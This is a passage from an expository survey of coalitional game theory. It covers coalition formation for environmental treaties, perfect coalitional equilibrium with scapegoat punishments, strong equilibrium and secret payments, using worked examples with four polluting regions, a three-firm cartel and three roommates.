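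These three players still reach full cooperation. Heitzig proves that three players do so at any discount factor, again assuming no ties if one member can end an agreement. With three players, the only way to keep moving without reaching the grand coalition is to form a pair, dissolve it and start again. But anyone who dissolves the pair also helped to form it, and a player can't gain from both moves.

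Larger groups also reach a global agreement if the distributional stakes are small enough that every player prefers its worst possible global agreement to its best possible smaller arrangement. Heitzig proves this when ending an agreement requires everyone's consent. The proof is incomplete when any single member can end the agreement, because players might refuse to sign if they expect someone to end it at once.

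The regions don't meet this condition. A region that forms a pair, then admits a third member and finally the fourth, ends up with 6.5, while one that stays outside a group of three earns 9.5 even without a global agreement. So none of the three results covers four patient regions. But Heitzig searched numerically for equilibria in clean-up games like this one and in markets with four firms, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. Every equilibrium in the search ended in a grand coalition, which suggests that endless regrouping is unusual in these models but doesn't rule it out.

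### Why patience makes it harder

Patient players might seem more likely to reach full cooperation, since they care more about its lasting benefits. But patience also makes it cheaper to hold out for a better share. Take three regions, two of which have already formed a pair. The pair's members earn 3 each and the outsider earns 4.5. If all three sign now, the members will get 4 each and the outsider 5.5. If the pair first dissolves, its members will earn 2.5 each for one period, but all three can then sign as equals and earn 4.5 each. The average payoff to a member from dissolving is

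(1 − δ) × 2.5 + δ × 4.5,

which is more than 4 if δ is above 3/4. Patient members therefore dissolve the pair before signing, if they expect everyone to sign in the next period.

Three regions still eventually reach a global agreement. With four or more, some region may always have a reason to wait. Each period that four regions spend with three in a group and one alone lowers their combined payoff by 6. Averaged over all future periods, this loss is 6(1 − δ), or only 0.06 if δ is 0.99. By contrast, the difference between a region's best and worst global agreements is 11 − 6.5 = 4.5 in every period, however patient the region is.

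Heitzig's paper gives a four-player example in which two pairs take turns forming and dissolving, and all four players never cooperate at once. The example met an earlier version of the conditions, which didn't count staying put as a move, but it fails the current version. With δ = 1/2, player A's long-run value cycles through 32, 64, 8 and 16. When its value is 64, player A would rather stay than move on to 8, so the process must sometimes stay put to meet the current conditions.

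The same argument rules out any cycle with a fixed order. A player's value can't rise at every step, because it must return to its starting point. When the value is highest, the player prefers staying to the next step. The player's favourite allowed move must then have some chance of happening, and that move can't be the next step in the cycle. When Heitzig let players make random mistakes, the two-pair cycle appeared, but it took up less of the time as mistakes became rarer.

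No one has proved whether players can regroup forever in a random order. This question matters most for patient players who can each end an agreement alone, the case Heitzig considers most realistic for treaties and for automated negotiators that can reach deals in seconds.

Patience helps if signatories divide the gain in their long-run values rather than, as assumed so far, the gain in their per-period payoffs. A global agreement that lasts then raises everyone's long-run value, so no one benefits from waiting for a better starting point. Patient players reach a grand coalition if ending agreements takes unanimous consent and the payments needed to share the gains this way don't grow too quickly as δ approaches 1. If every agreement also benefits its signatories jointly in the long run, players reach a grand coalition at any discount factor and under either rule for ending agreements.

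### Letting one country leave at a time

Heitzig's model excludes the case in which one country leaves a treaty and the rest carry on. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) centres on that case. Its model can start from any group of signatories. At each step, countries join or leave if they benefit from doing so, and the next step depends only on who is in the treaty now. Membership eventually settles into either a stable treaty (an absorbing state) or a repeating cycle.

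The members then share the treaty's payoff. Along each possible path to the treaty, a country's share reflects how much the group's payoff changed when that country joined or left. Its final share is the average across paths, weighted by their probabilities. Grabisch and colleagues count only paths that leave each country with at least what it could earn alone.

They also add a cost for leaving, which could reflect the harm to the remaining members, who must cover the treaty's running costs with fewer contributors. In their example, where some countries are more vulnerable to pollution than others, this cost can make the stable treaty larger.

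In the four-region example, a region that leaves the full agreement gains 1.5, so an exit cost above 1.5 would keep all four in. But a region outside a group of three would lose the same 1.5 by joining, so if the regions start out separate and join one at a time, they stop at three and the exit cost never applies.

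## How repeated play deters groups from breaking away

In the last section's models, today's groups determine which groups can form next. Now suppose again that the four regions can't sign agreements and face the same choices every year. The past then matters only through how the regions expect each other to respond to it.

The grim trigger relies on such expectations, and it deters a region from defecting alone if δ is at least 1/2. But regions that can talk to each other can also defect together. Ali and Liu define a perfect coalitional equilibrium as a plan for repeated play that deters both groups and individuals from defecting.

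In their model, the plan prescribes an outcome for each period, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. A coalition can block that outcome and bring about another one within its power, a′. When regions block, they change their own clean-up for that year while the others do what the plan prescribed. From the next year on, everyone can respond. Blocking pays if, for every member i of the coalition,

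(1 − δ)vᵢ(a′) + δUᵢ(block) > Uᵢ(no block).

Here vᵢ(a′) is what player i earns in the period of the block. Uᵢ(block) is its average payoff per period afterwards, when everyone follows the plan's response to the block. Uᵢ(no block) is its average payoff if nobody blocks. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no coalition can satisfy this inequality after any history. If we check only single players, this is subgame perfect equilibrium, the usual standard for credible threats in repeated games.

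When the discount factor δ is 0, players care only about the current period, so the plan can prescribe only core outcomes. If the core isn't empty, repeating one core outcome forever is an equilibrium at every δ, because no group needs to be deterred from breaking away. Promises and punishments matter for outcomes outside the core, which means every outcome when the core is empty.

### Three roommates

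Ali and Liu's first example is the roommate game from the last section with different numbers. The players are Ann, Bella and Carol, and their monthly payoffs are as follows.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they choose only once, the core is empty, because the partner who earns 2 can always do better by leaving to join the person left out.

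If they choose every month, a threat like the one in Vartiainen's model can keep Ann and Bella together. If Bella leaves to live with Carol, she earns 3 for a month, but from the next month on Carol lives with Ann, and Bella lives alone. Bella stays with Ann if

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 ≤ 2,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

Similar threats protect the other two pairs. In each case, the person who abandons a roommate gains 1 for a month and then loses 1 in every later month. The person who takes her in is not punished. Carol, who helped Bella break the first arrangement, even ends up with her favourite roommate, Ann.

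### Players whose payoffs always move together

The threat against Bella works because Bella and Carol have different interests. Ali and Liu show what happens when two players' interests coincide. Suppose two players each choose between a right action and a wrong one. Each earns 1 if both choose the right action and 0 otherwise. If each expects the other to choose the wrong action, neither can gain by changing alone, so they can earn 0 forever in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

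A perfect coalitional equilibrium can't punish the pair for blocking. Let w be the pair's lowest average payoff in any such equilibrium, and let δ be the discount factor. The pair can always block, choose the right actions and earn 1 for one period. Whatever the plan prescribes next must also be an equilibrium, so it gives the pair at least w. Blocking is therefore worth at least (1 − δ) + δw, and w can't be lower than that. This requires w to be at least 1, so the pair earns 1 in every such equilibrium.

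Patient players can be stuck with payoffs close to 0 if one payoff changes, so that player 1 loses a tiny amount and player 2 gains the same amount when player 1 chooses the right action and player 2 the wrong one. The pair blocks only if both players gain, and the plan can now treat them differently afterwards. When the plan pushes player 1's payoff down, player 2 can still have something to lose and then refuses to join the block.

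A group is protected only if its members have equivalent payoffs, meaning that each member's payoff is always a positive multiple of any other member's plus a constant. Ranking the outcomes the same way isn't enough, because a plan can still hurt one member more than another by changing the order in which outcomes occur. Ali and Liu define a player's coalitional minmax as the lowest payoff that the remaining players can force on it when it responds jointly with all the players whose payoffs are equivalent to its own. In the first version of the two-player game, each player's ordinary minmax is 0, but its coalitional minmax is 1.

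No two regions have equivalent payoffs, because a region that cleans up more than its neighbour bears a higher cost for the same air. No two firms have equivalent payoffs either, because one can gain sales while the other loses them. The coalitional minmax therefore equals the ordinary minmax in both examples, which is 0.5 for a region and 0 for a firm.

### Punishing one member

Ali and Liu's first theorem shows that, at every δ, a perfect coalitional equilibrium gives each player at least their coalitional minmax. It also shows that any feasible payoffs that give every player more than this are the outcome of some perfect coalitional equilibrium if players are patient enough.

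The first part extends the argument about the pair. Players with equivalent payoffs gain and lose together, so they act like one player. If a plan gave them less than their coalitional minmax, they could do better by playing their best response in every period. At least one of those blocks, taken alone, would then have to benefit one of them, and so all of them.

The second part relies on the fact that a coalition blocks only if all its members agree, so the plan has to deter only one of them. That member is the scapegoat. Peter DeMarzo had studied scapegoats in games of limited length in 1992. Ali and Liu adapt a plan that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin designed in 1986 to deter lone defectors. When no two players have equivalent payoffs, it works like this:

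1. The players follow the intended outcome until some coalition blocks it.
2. One member of that coalition becomes the scapegoat. The other players hold it to its minmax for a set number of periods, and they spare the rest of the coalition.
3. Everyone then moves for good to an outcome that is worse for the scapegoat than the original one. Each player has its own outcome of this kind, and does worse there than in any other player's.
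4. If the scapegoat blocks alone during its punishment, the punishment starts again. If it blocks with others, one of them becomes the new scapegoat.

A scapegoat that blocks alone can't earn more than its minmax in that period, so restarting its punishment is enough to deter it. If other players help, it might earn much more, so the plan has to deter one of the helpers instead.

The punishers also need a reason to carry out the punishment, which may hurt them more than it hurts the scapegoat. A punisher that refuses becomes the next scapegoat and ends up in its own worst permanent outcome instead of the current scapegoat's. A patient player will accept a temporary loss to avoid that. The punishment has to last longer when players are more patient, so that it always takes up about the same share of their discounted future.

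Groups are therefore no harder to deter than individuals when players are patient and their interests differ even slightly. The theorem supports the same payoffs as the folk theorem, which considers only lone defectors. It also covers games such as the roommates game, where no arrangement is stable if the players choose only once. But it doesn't establish how patient the players must be, and a plan that stops lone defectors may still fail against groups.

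### Why equal punishments fail

The grim trigger is a plan of that kind. Suppose all four regions go back to 4 units for one year of the punishment. Each then earns 8 that year instead of 3.5. The plan prescribes 1 unit for the following year whether or not they do this, so each region gains 4.5 and loses nothing later. They can do this every year, so a region considering defection has no reason to expect the punishment to happen. Smaller groups would also abandon the punishment, since a pair could raise its members' payoffs to 4 for a year and a group of three could raise them to 5.5.

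Patience doesn't help identical players cooperate if they must all do the same thing after every history. Ali and Liu prove that such a plan can be a perfect coalitional equilibrium only if the best outcome with equal actions is already in the core. The proof follows the one for the pair whose payoffs always move together. Let x be the lowest payoff in any equilibrium of this kind, and let x̂ be the highest payoff that equal actions can give. All the players together can block, earn x̂ for a period and get at least x afterwards, so x must be at least (1 − δ)x̂ + δx, and therefore at least x̂. This means the players have no punishment worse than the best equal outcome with which to deter a coalition from breaking away.

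The best equal outcome for the regions is 4 units each. It isn't in the core because a region gains by defecting alone, so no equal plan is stable at any δ. The three-firm cartel fails for the same reason. Ali and Liu's own example is a prisoners' dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets −1. The grim trigger deters a lone defector if δ is at least 1/3, but the two players would jointly abandon the punishment.

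Shorter punishments have the same weakness if everyone shares them equally. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on implicit cartels, covers carrot-and-stick strategies, which punish a breach and then reward good behaviour. If the punishment is a price war in which all the firms overproduce equally, they would do better to skip it together, earn the cartel profit immediately and face the same price war a period later.

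### A one-period punishment for the four regions

An unequal punishment can avoid this problem. The plan below takes the idea of a scapegoat from Ali and Liu's paper, but its calculation for the four regions is new.

The four regions each clean up 4 units and earn 8. If a group blocks, the member who earns the least that year becomes the scapegoat. The next year, the scapegoat cleans up 4 units and the other three clean up 2 each. Total clean-up is 10, so the scapegoat earns 10 − 8 = 2 and each of the others earns 10 − 2 = 8. The year after, all four go back to 4 units each.

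A region loses 6 in one year by being the scapegoat, and a region that is about to block discounts this loss to 6δ. The plan works if, for every possible block, the member that would become the scapegoat gains no more than 6δ in the year of the block.

In the years of full cooperation, a group's worst-paid member can't earn more than the group's average, so we only need to find the highest average each group can reach while the players outside it clean up 4 units each.

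| Regions that block | Their best joint choice | Highest average payoff | Gain over 8 | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 unit | 12.5 | 4.5 | 3/4 |
| Two | 2 units each | 10 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Three | 3 units each | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| All four | 4 units each | 8 | 0 | any |

A member who breaks away alone is the hardest to deter. Larger groups gain less per member from breaking away because they take into account more of the damage from reduced clean-up.

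The plan must also deter blocks during the punishment year. If the scapegoat blocks alone, it becomes the scapegoat again. If it blocks with others, whichever of the others earns least becomes the next scapegoat. The table gives the most the next scapegoat could gain. If the current scapegoat takes part in a block, it must earn at least the 2 it would get by accepting its punishment.

| Regions that block | Next scapegoat | Its largest gain | δ needed |
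|---|---|---|---|
| The scapegoat alone | The same region | 4.5 | 3/4 |
| One other region | That region | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| Two others | The worse-paid of the two | 0 | any |
| All three others | The worst-paid of the three | 0.5 | 1/12 |
| The scapegoat and one other | The other region | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| The scapegoat and two others | The worse-paid of those two | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| All four | The worst-paid of the other three | 1.64 | 0.28 |

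So the plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if δ is at least 3/4.

The grim trigger fails because all four would gain from a joint return to 4 units each. Here only the scapegoat would gain, since the other three already earn 8. All four could still gain for a year if the scapegoat cleaned up 5 units and the others 4, which would give the scapegoat 4.5 and the others 9. But one of those three would be the next scapegoat, gaining 1 now and losing 6 a year later.

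The plan must not punish the current scapegoat again for a deviation that others joined. Suppose it did, and the scapegoat cleaned up 4 units while the others each cleaned up 3.9. The scapegoat would earn the least, 7.7 against about 8.1 for each of the others, but it would gain 5.7 at once. At a δ of 3/4, it would lose only 4.5 from another punishment, so all four would agree to the block.

A harsher punishment works for less patient regions. If the three others clean up only 1 unit each during the punishment, the scapegoat earns −1 and they earn 6.5 each. The scapegoat now loses 9, and checking the same groups gives a threshold of 1/2, the same as the grim trigger's threshold against lone defectors. If they clean up 0.7 units each, the threshold is about 0.46. Cooperation can therefore last in part of the range between 3/8 and 1/2, where the grim trigger can't deter even a single region.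 But the three innocent regions now lose money by punishing, which matters if all four can agree to call the punishment off.

### The cartel

The same kind of calculation works for the three firms. After a breach, the scapegoat produces nothing for one period while the other two produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. Then the cartel resumes, and each firm produces 2 units and earns 12. The scapegoat therefore loses the 12 it would have earned in the cartel during the punishment period.

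A firm that cheats alone gains 4, so deterring it takes a δ of at least 1/3. Two firms that cheat together gain only 0.5 each, and all three can't gain together because the cartel already earns the highest possible total. A scapegoat that ignored the punishment would produce 2 units and earn 4, and deterring this also takes a δ of at least 1/3. During the punishment, the other two already compete as separate firms, so neither gains by changing its output alone. They could gain 2 each by cutting output together, but one of them would then lose 12. Including the scapegoat in the deal doesn't raise that gain. The plan therefore deters both single firms and groups from cheating if δ is at least 1/3, while the grim trigger needs a δ of at least 4/7.

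Larrea and Ruiz (2015), in *Simple coalitional strategy profiles in repeated games*, had already shown that several kinds of plan can sustain an equally shared monopoly profit in repeated Cournot competition. They require that no coalition other than the grand coalition ever wants to deviate. Ali and Liu's definition also counts joint deviations by all the players, which rule out equal punishments.

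### Majority voting

Repeated play can also stabilise votes. In the earlier game with an empty core, any two of the three players can seize the whole prize. Suppose the players divide a prize of 1 in every period.

Suppose the three players share equally under this threat. If two of them impose another division, whichever of the two gets less becomes the scapegoat and receives nothing from then on, while the other two players get 1/2 each. The scapegoat therefore gets at most 1/2 for one period and then nothing, which is no better than 1/3 forever if δ is at least 1/3.

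The scapegoat will try to win over one of the others, and could offer that player the whole prize for one period. Under the plan, a player who accepts becomes the new scapegoat, so accepting is worth 1 − δ, compared with 1/2 for refusing. The threat therefore deters the player from accepting if δ is at least 1/2.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Sita Slavov studied repeated majority votes of this kind in 2009. A Condorcet winner is a policy that a majority prefers to any alternative, and often none exists. Bernheim and Slavov defined a dynamic version, in which voters also consider how today's vote affects later ones. According to Ali and Liu, this version coincides with perfect coalitional equilibrium in elections.

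In the voting plan, the division stays the same until somebody blocks it. Ali and Liu, generalising a result of Bernheim and Slavov, prove that under two conditions such constant plans can support every payoff that more complicated plans can. What a coalition can get by blocking must not depend on what the plan prescribed, and the set of possible payoffs must include every weighted average of any two payoffs in it. Voting over a prize meets both conditions. The example of the regions doesn't meet the first, because a region that blocks alone can earn 12.5 when the others clean up 4 units each but only 6.5 when they clean up 2.

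Repeated play can also restrain a player with a veto. Suppose three players divide a prize, and any change needs the approval of player 1 and one other player. In the core of the one-off vote, player 1 takes everything. Ali and Liu show that equal shares can last in repeated play if any departure leads to player 1 taking the whole prize from then on. Player 1 would gain from a departure but needs a partner. The most player 1 can offer a partner is the whole prize for one period, which is worth 1 − δ. The partner refuses if this is at most 1/3, the value of keeping equal shares, so δ must be at least 2/3.

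### What the players can see

These plans require the players to know who blocked. In the roommate example, if Ann and Bella were supposed to share and both end up alone, the other players can't tell from the arrangement which of them left. Ali and Liu assume that everyone observes the blocking coalition. They defend this as the natural starting point because most work on repeated games begins with players who observe everything.

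The regions only have to observe each other's clean-up and treat those that changed theirs as the blocking group. A silent partner that helped arrange the block but cleaned up as planned would escape punishment. The plan still works because it deters the regions that would change their clean-up.

Inaccurate measurements are a more serious problem, since the regions might punish one that kept to the plan or fail to notice one that broke it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study large groups in which random noise affects what players learn about each other's behaviour. Cooperation is impossible in such groups if the amount of information available per player is much smaller than the discount rate, which measures how impatient the players are.

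### What the players expect

In Ali and Liu's model, a blocking coalition agrees on what to do for one period. Its members can block again later, but they can't commit to doing so. A group that could make long-term commitments would be harder to deter.

The members of a departing group also can't change what everyone expects to happen next. The scapegoat in the regional plan loses 6 only if the other regions actually cut their clean-up to 2 units the following year. If the group could persuade everyone to forget the breach, the threat would fail. Ali and Liu reply that the shared expectation is at least consistent, because the players can see that no coalition will gain by departing from the plan at any later stage. This doesn't explain how the players came to share it. In Miller and Watson's *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (2025), a group of insiders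 instead negotiates the plan and can renegotiate it, and its agreements also coordinate what outsiders do.

Joseph Greenberg's 1989 work on repeated games uses a standard of behaviour, which lists the acceptable future paths after each history without specifying which of them will occur. A coalition rejects a path only if it can deviate so that every member prefers every acceptable continuation to staying on the path. The standard is stable if no coalition rejects a listed path and every unlisted path is rejected by at least one coalition. Greenberg showed that when only individuals can deviate and the list is the same after every history, the largest stable list contains exactly the paths of subgame perfect equilibria.

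Greenberg suggested the same exercise for coalitions but proved no general result. Ali and Liu (2026) complete it in *On Conservative Stable Standard of Behavior and Perfect Coalitional Equilibrium*, proving that the largest stable list contains exactly the paths of perfect coalitional equilibria. The same paths are therefore possible whether players know precisely what will follow a block or block only when they are sure to gain. This is because a plan can always follow a block with the acceptable path that is worst for one of the blocking players.

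The same paper gives a practical test for whether a path is the outcome of a perfect coalitional equilibrium. The path passes if and only if we can find one punishment path for each player that meets the following condition. For every possible block of the original path or of any punishment path, at least one member of the blocking coalition must not gain if that member's punishment path follows. The regional plan meets this condition with four punishment paths, each consisting of one year with a different scapegoat followed by full cooperation.

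### Groups that might themselves split

In this model, members of a blocking coalition can rely on each other to do what they agreed for that period, which may give groups too much power. Suppose two regions agree to cut their clean-up from 4 units to 2, which would earn them 10 each that year. Either could earn 10.5 by secretly dropping to 1 unit instead, so without a binding agreement neither can trust the other.

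In 1987, Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a stricter requirement for deviations, called coalition-proofness, which they define starting from the smallest groups. A lone player's choice is coalition-proof if it is that player's best choice. A larger group's choices are self-enforcing if every smaller group within it is making a coalition-proof choice, given what the others do. These choices are coalition-proof if they are self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing set of choices would make everyone in the group better off.

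Chung (2004), in *Coalition-Stable Equilibria in Repeated Games*, also counts only group deviations that would survive further deviations. Ali and Liu apply coalition-proofness to each period of a repeated game, with payoffs that include the future consequences of current actions. Fewer deviations count as credible, so every perfect coalitional equilibrium passes this weaker test, as do some other plans. But players still can't earn less than their coalitional minmax, and in the limit as δ approaches 1, the two definitions support the same payoffs.

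They can still disagree about a particular plan, such as the grim trigger for the four regions. During the punishment, a joint return to 4 units isn't credible, because the plan calls for 1 unit the next year whatever happens, and each region would gain 4.5 by dropping to 1 unit. During cooperation, two regions that defect together can expect each other to clean up only 1 unit, since cooperation will end anyway. They would each earn 9.5 for a year and 3.5 in every later year, which is worse than 8 forever if δ is above 1/4. Three regions that defected together would each earn only 6.5 even in the first year. So the grim trigger passes the coalition-proof test if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for lone defectors.

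Groups would therefore undo the grim trigger if they could hold their members to a joint move for one year, and the regions would then need a scapegoat. Otherwise, the scapegoat plan would still work, but the simpler grim trigger would be enough.

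## Groups that can act as a single player

The scapegoat plans assume that members of a blocking group can't commit to a joint plan beyond one period or secretly compensate the member who is punished. A group that can do either is much harder to split.

### Committing to a joint plan

Aumann studied groups that can commit in a 1959 paper, *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*. Players repeat the same game forever and care only about their long-run average payoff, so payoffs from any finite number of periods don't matter. A plan is a strong equilibrium if no group could give all its members a higher average by switching to another joint plan while everyone else keeps to theirs. Players outside the group still react to a breach, because their plans include responses to it.

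*Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) summarises the result that strong equilibria of the repeated game give exactly the same payoffs as the "acceptable" outcomes of the game played once. These are the outcomes in the beta core, which no group can block even if it sees the outsiders' actions before it replies. Both definitions let players randomize jointly.

If an outcome is in the beta core, then for each group, the outsiders have some action against which no reply makes all the group's members better off. Players follow the outcome and, if a group breaks away, the outsiders switch to that action and keep playing it. The group's gain before the switch disappears in the long-run average. Varying their replies over time gives the group's members no more than they could get by randomizing. If another player later turns out to belong to the group, the outsiders switch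 to the action that works against the larger group. This can happen at most as many times as there are players.

Now suppose an outcome is not in the beta core. Then some group has a profitable reply to every action the outsiders could take. Its members know the plan and everything that has happened, so in each period they can work out what the outsiders will do, or with what probabilities, and choose the right reply. They gain in every period, so the outcome can't be a strong equilibrium. This is why the theorem involves the beta core and not the alpha core, in which a group can block an outcome only if it has a single action that works against everything the outsiders could do.

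*Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) points out that the folk theorem for Nash equilibria is the special case in which every breakaway group has one member.

Sometimes players will accept only an arrangement that changes from round to round. In an example from Aumann's 1960 paper, player 1 can end the game with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, or let player 2 choose between payoffs of 6 and 0 or 0 and 6. None of these three results can last. Player 1 would reject 0 and 6 because player 1 can always get 2, and player 2 would reject 6 and 0 because player 2 can always get at least 1. Both would reject 2 and 1 because they can average 3 each by alternating between the other two results.

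In a perfect coalitional equilibrium, any two of the three roommates could stay together, because a woman who left her roommate would soon lose the new one. That threat doesn't deter a pair who can commit to living together for good. When Ann and Bella share, Bella earns 2 a month and Carol earns 1. Bella and Carol would earn 3 and 2 by committing to each other, so Bella leaves Ann. The same argument breaks up the other two pairs.

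The only stable average payoffs are 2 each, which the three can get by taking turns with the room. Each possible pair gives one partner 3 and the other 2. Nobody can average 3 without living with her favourite for good, which we have just ruled out, so the partner who would get 3 always gains by leaving. The pair will therefore leave unless the other partner already averages at least 2. Each woman is that other partner in one of the pairs, so all three must average at least 2, and their payoffs add up to 6 whenever two of them share.

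But Bella and Carol need a real commitment, since Carol would later want to leave Bella for Ann. Ali and Liu object to strong equilibrium because it allows a group to deviate to long-term plans that its own members would not carry out.

### Whether the punishers would carry out the threat

Strong equilibrium also allows threats that are not credible. When payoffs are long-run averages, the grim trigger is a strong equilibrium for the four regions. After a breach, the outsiders do 1 unit each forever, so a region that breaches alone averages 3.5, a pair 4 each and a group of three 5.5 each, all less than the 8 each gets under full cooperation. But as before, all four would gain by calling off the punishment.

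Rubinstein (1980), in *Strong perfect equilibrium in supergames*, requires that no group can gain by deviating together after any history, including one in which someone has broken the agreement. If groups can't randomize jointly, this stricter requirement allows the same payoffs as the original one.

This can happen with the regions. Suppose that after any breach, including a breach of the punishment itself, everyone does 1 unit for one year and then cooperation resumes. A region that keeps defecting earns 12.5 and 3.5 in alternate years, an average of 8, which is no better than cooperating. A pair that does the same averages at most 6.75 each, and a group of three at most 6. All four together can never average more than 8 each. They would still like to skip the punishment year, but each would gain only 4.5 once, which does not change an average over infinitely many years.

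The result therefore depends on players not caring about any single year. Rubinstein also considers the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals, so one good year counts. An example shows that credibility does matter under this criterion. The plan above fails because the four regions could ignore the punishment for good and stay 4.5 ahead forever. Something similar happens with discounting, where equal punishments never deter all groups.

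The usual objection to the beta core, that outsiders may have to hurt themselves to limit a group's payoff, applies here too. *Refinements of the β-core and the strong equilibrium and the Aumann proposition* (1988) requires the outsiders' response to be a best reply to what the departing group does. With this requirement, the modified strong equilibria all lie in the modified beta core, as in Aumann's theorem, but the paper doesn't establish the converse.

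### Payments that everyone can see

Payments between members seem like a natural way to keep a group together, because if a block raises the group's total payoff, the winners can compensate the scapegoat. In Ali and Liu's model, any player can voluntarily pay any other in each period, and a blocking group can change its payments as well as its actions. The results are the same whether outsiders keep making the payments that the plan prescribed or stop paying the group.

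Payments that everyone can see make groups weaker. A plan can base the choice of scapegoat on who paid whom, so the scapegoat can always be someone who didn't receive enough to make up for the punishment. Public payments can even divide players whose interests were identical. In the game where two players earn 1 each only if both choose the right action, every perfect coalitional equilibrium without payments gives them 1 each. With public payments, a plan can respond to a block by making one player pay the other in later periods, so the two no longer gain and lose together. Patient players can then end up with almost 0 each.

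Ali and Liu prove in general that, with public payments, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its individual minmax, so coalitional minmaxes no longer matter.

In their example, a firm buys up to 10 units each period from two suppliers, either of which could provide all 10. Each unit is worth $1 to the firm and costs the suppliers nothing, so there is a surplus of $10 to divide each period. If the parties dealt only once, the firm would keep the whole $10, because if one supplier got any of it, the firm and the other supplier could exclude that supplier and split its share.

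Suppose that the firm instead gets 4 and each supplier gets 3, and that δ = 2/3. If the firm and one supplier cut out the other, the plan depends on what the firm earned in that period:

- If it earned 4 or more, the firm keeps the whole surplus from then on.
- If it earned less than 4, everyone ignores the breach and goes back to 4, 3 and 3.

In the first case, the supplier that helps gets at most 6 for one period and nothing afterwards. Its average payoff is at most (1/3) × 6 = 2, which is less than 3, so it refuses. The punishment has to deter the supplier because the firm would benefit from it. In the second case, the firm would lose money today and gain nothing later, so it refuses. The same plan works for any δ of at least 1/2, since 6(1 − δ) is then at most 3.

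### Payments that outsiders can't see

Now suppose the other supplier can see that the firm and its rival made a separate deal but can't see the price. The plan then can't depend on whether the firm earned 4 that period.

If every breach leads to the firm keeping everything, the firm can give its partner supplier the entire 10 today. That supplier then averages (1/3) × 10 = 3.33, more than 3, and the firm averages (2/3) × 10 = 6.67, more than 4. If no breach changes the plan, the two can share the excluded supplier's 3.

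No other plan works either. Let w be the lowest total that the firm and one supplier get in any equilibrium. They can always block, earn 10 today and get at least w later, so blocking is worth at least 10(1 − δ) + δw to them. Because payments today can be of any size, they can split that amount so that both gain whenever it exceeds what the plan gives them. Therefore w must be at least 10(1 − δ) + δw, which means it is at least 10. The same is true of the firm and the other supplier, so both suppliers get nothing, however patient everyone is.

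Ali and Liu's general result treats each group that can make secret payments as one player with a minmax of its own:

m(C) = min over a of [max over a′ of Σ vᵢ(a′)].

Here a is any outcome the plan might prescribe, a′ is any outcome group C can move to from a, and the sum runs over C's members. If the plan depends only on what everyone can see, every equilibrium gives C a total payoff of at least m(C). Conversely, patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each such group more than m(C) and each player more than its individual minmax.

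The proof uses the fact that members can share any total gain so that everyone benefits. This requires payments to be worth as much to the recipient as they cost the payer. If part of each payment were lost, a group might gain overall without being able to make every member better off.

When player 1 had a veto over the division of a prize, equal shares could last if δ was at least 2/3. Ali and Liu show that with secret payments, player 1 again gets everything, because player 1 and either of the others can secure the whole prize between them. Under simple majority voting with secret payments, no plan is stable. Each of the three pairs can secure the whole prize of 1, so each pair would have to receive at least 1. Each player belongs to two pairs, so the three players would need at least 1.5 in total, which is more than the prize.

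### Public and private wages

Ali and Liu apply this to a labour market model that Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford published in 1982. Firms can hire several workers, each worker has at most one employer, and only employers and their own employees exchange money. If a group of firms and workers breaks away, its members cut their ties with everyone else and match among themselves. In the model, when some workers become more expensive, a firm doesn't drop workers whose wages haven't changed. This assumption guarantees that the core isn't empty.

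If everyone observes past wages, patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives each firm and worker a positive payoff. If only the employer and employee know the wage, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the core payoffs of the one-period market at every discount factor δ. This is because a firm and any set of workers can always secure what they produce together, and only core payoffs give every such group at least that much.

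When workers are identical, in the core they fill the jobs where they add the most, and each earns about what a worker adds in the least valuable of these jobs. Pay can't be higher than that, or the firm with that job would drop its worker. It also can't be lower than what a worker would add in the best unfilled job, or a firm would poach someone to fill it.

Suppose two firms compete for four workers who care only about pay. The table compares two made-up markets with private wages.

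| | Value falls slowly | Value falls quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best five jobs | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| Total from filling four | 34 | 28 |
| Pay per worker | 6 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| All workers | 24 to 28 | 8 to 16 |
| Both firms | 6 to 10 | 12 to 20 |

The firms earn more in the second market even though there is less to share. Ali and Liu prove that, in general, when the value of an extra worker falls more steeply, total surplus and workers' pay are lower but firms' profits are higher.

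So workers have more to gain from public wages in the second market. They could agree to hold out for almost 7 each, knowing that if any of them took a private deal with a firm, everyone's pay would return to between 2 and 4. In the first market, firms have more to gain. They could agree to pay very little and not to poach from each other, and any firm that poached would start a bidding war that returned pay to between 6 and 7. Workers also benefit from public wages when they outnumber the available jobs, since private wages then fall to zero.

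These results show what each side could achieve by coordinating, but not which side would succeed. Public wages make both kinds of agreement possible in both markets. Ali and Liu also mention a 2023 bargaining model by Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson in which transparency hurts workers for reasons unrelated to collusion.

### Threatening to report someone

A private deal can also undermine punishment when the person meant to report a breach uses the threat of reporting to extort money. Barron and Guo (2020), in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments*, cite an investigation of the lodging site Airbnb, which found that some hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute, then discouraged refund requests by writing scathing reviews of guests who complained.

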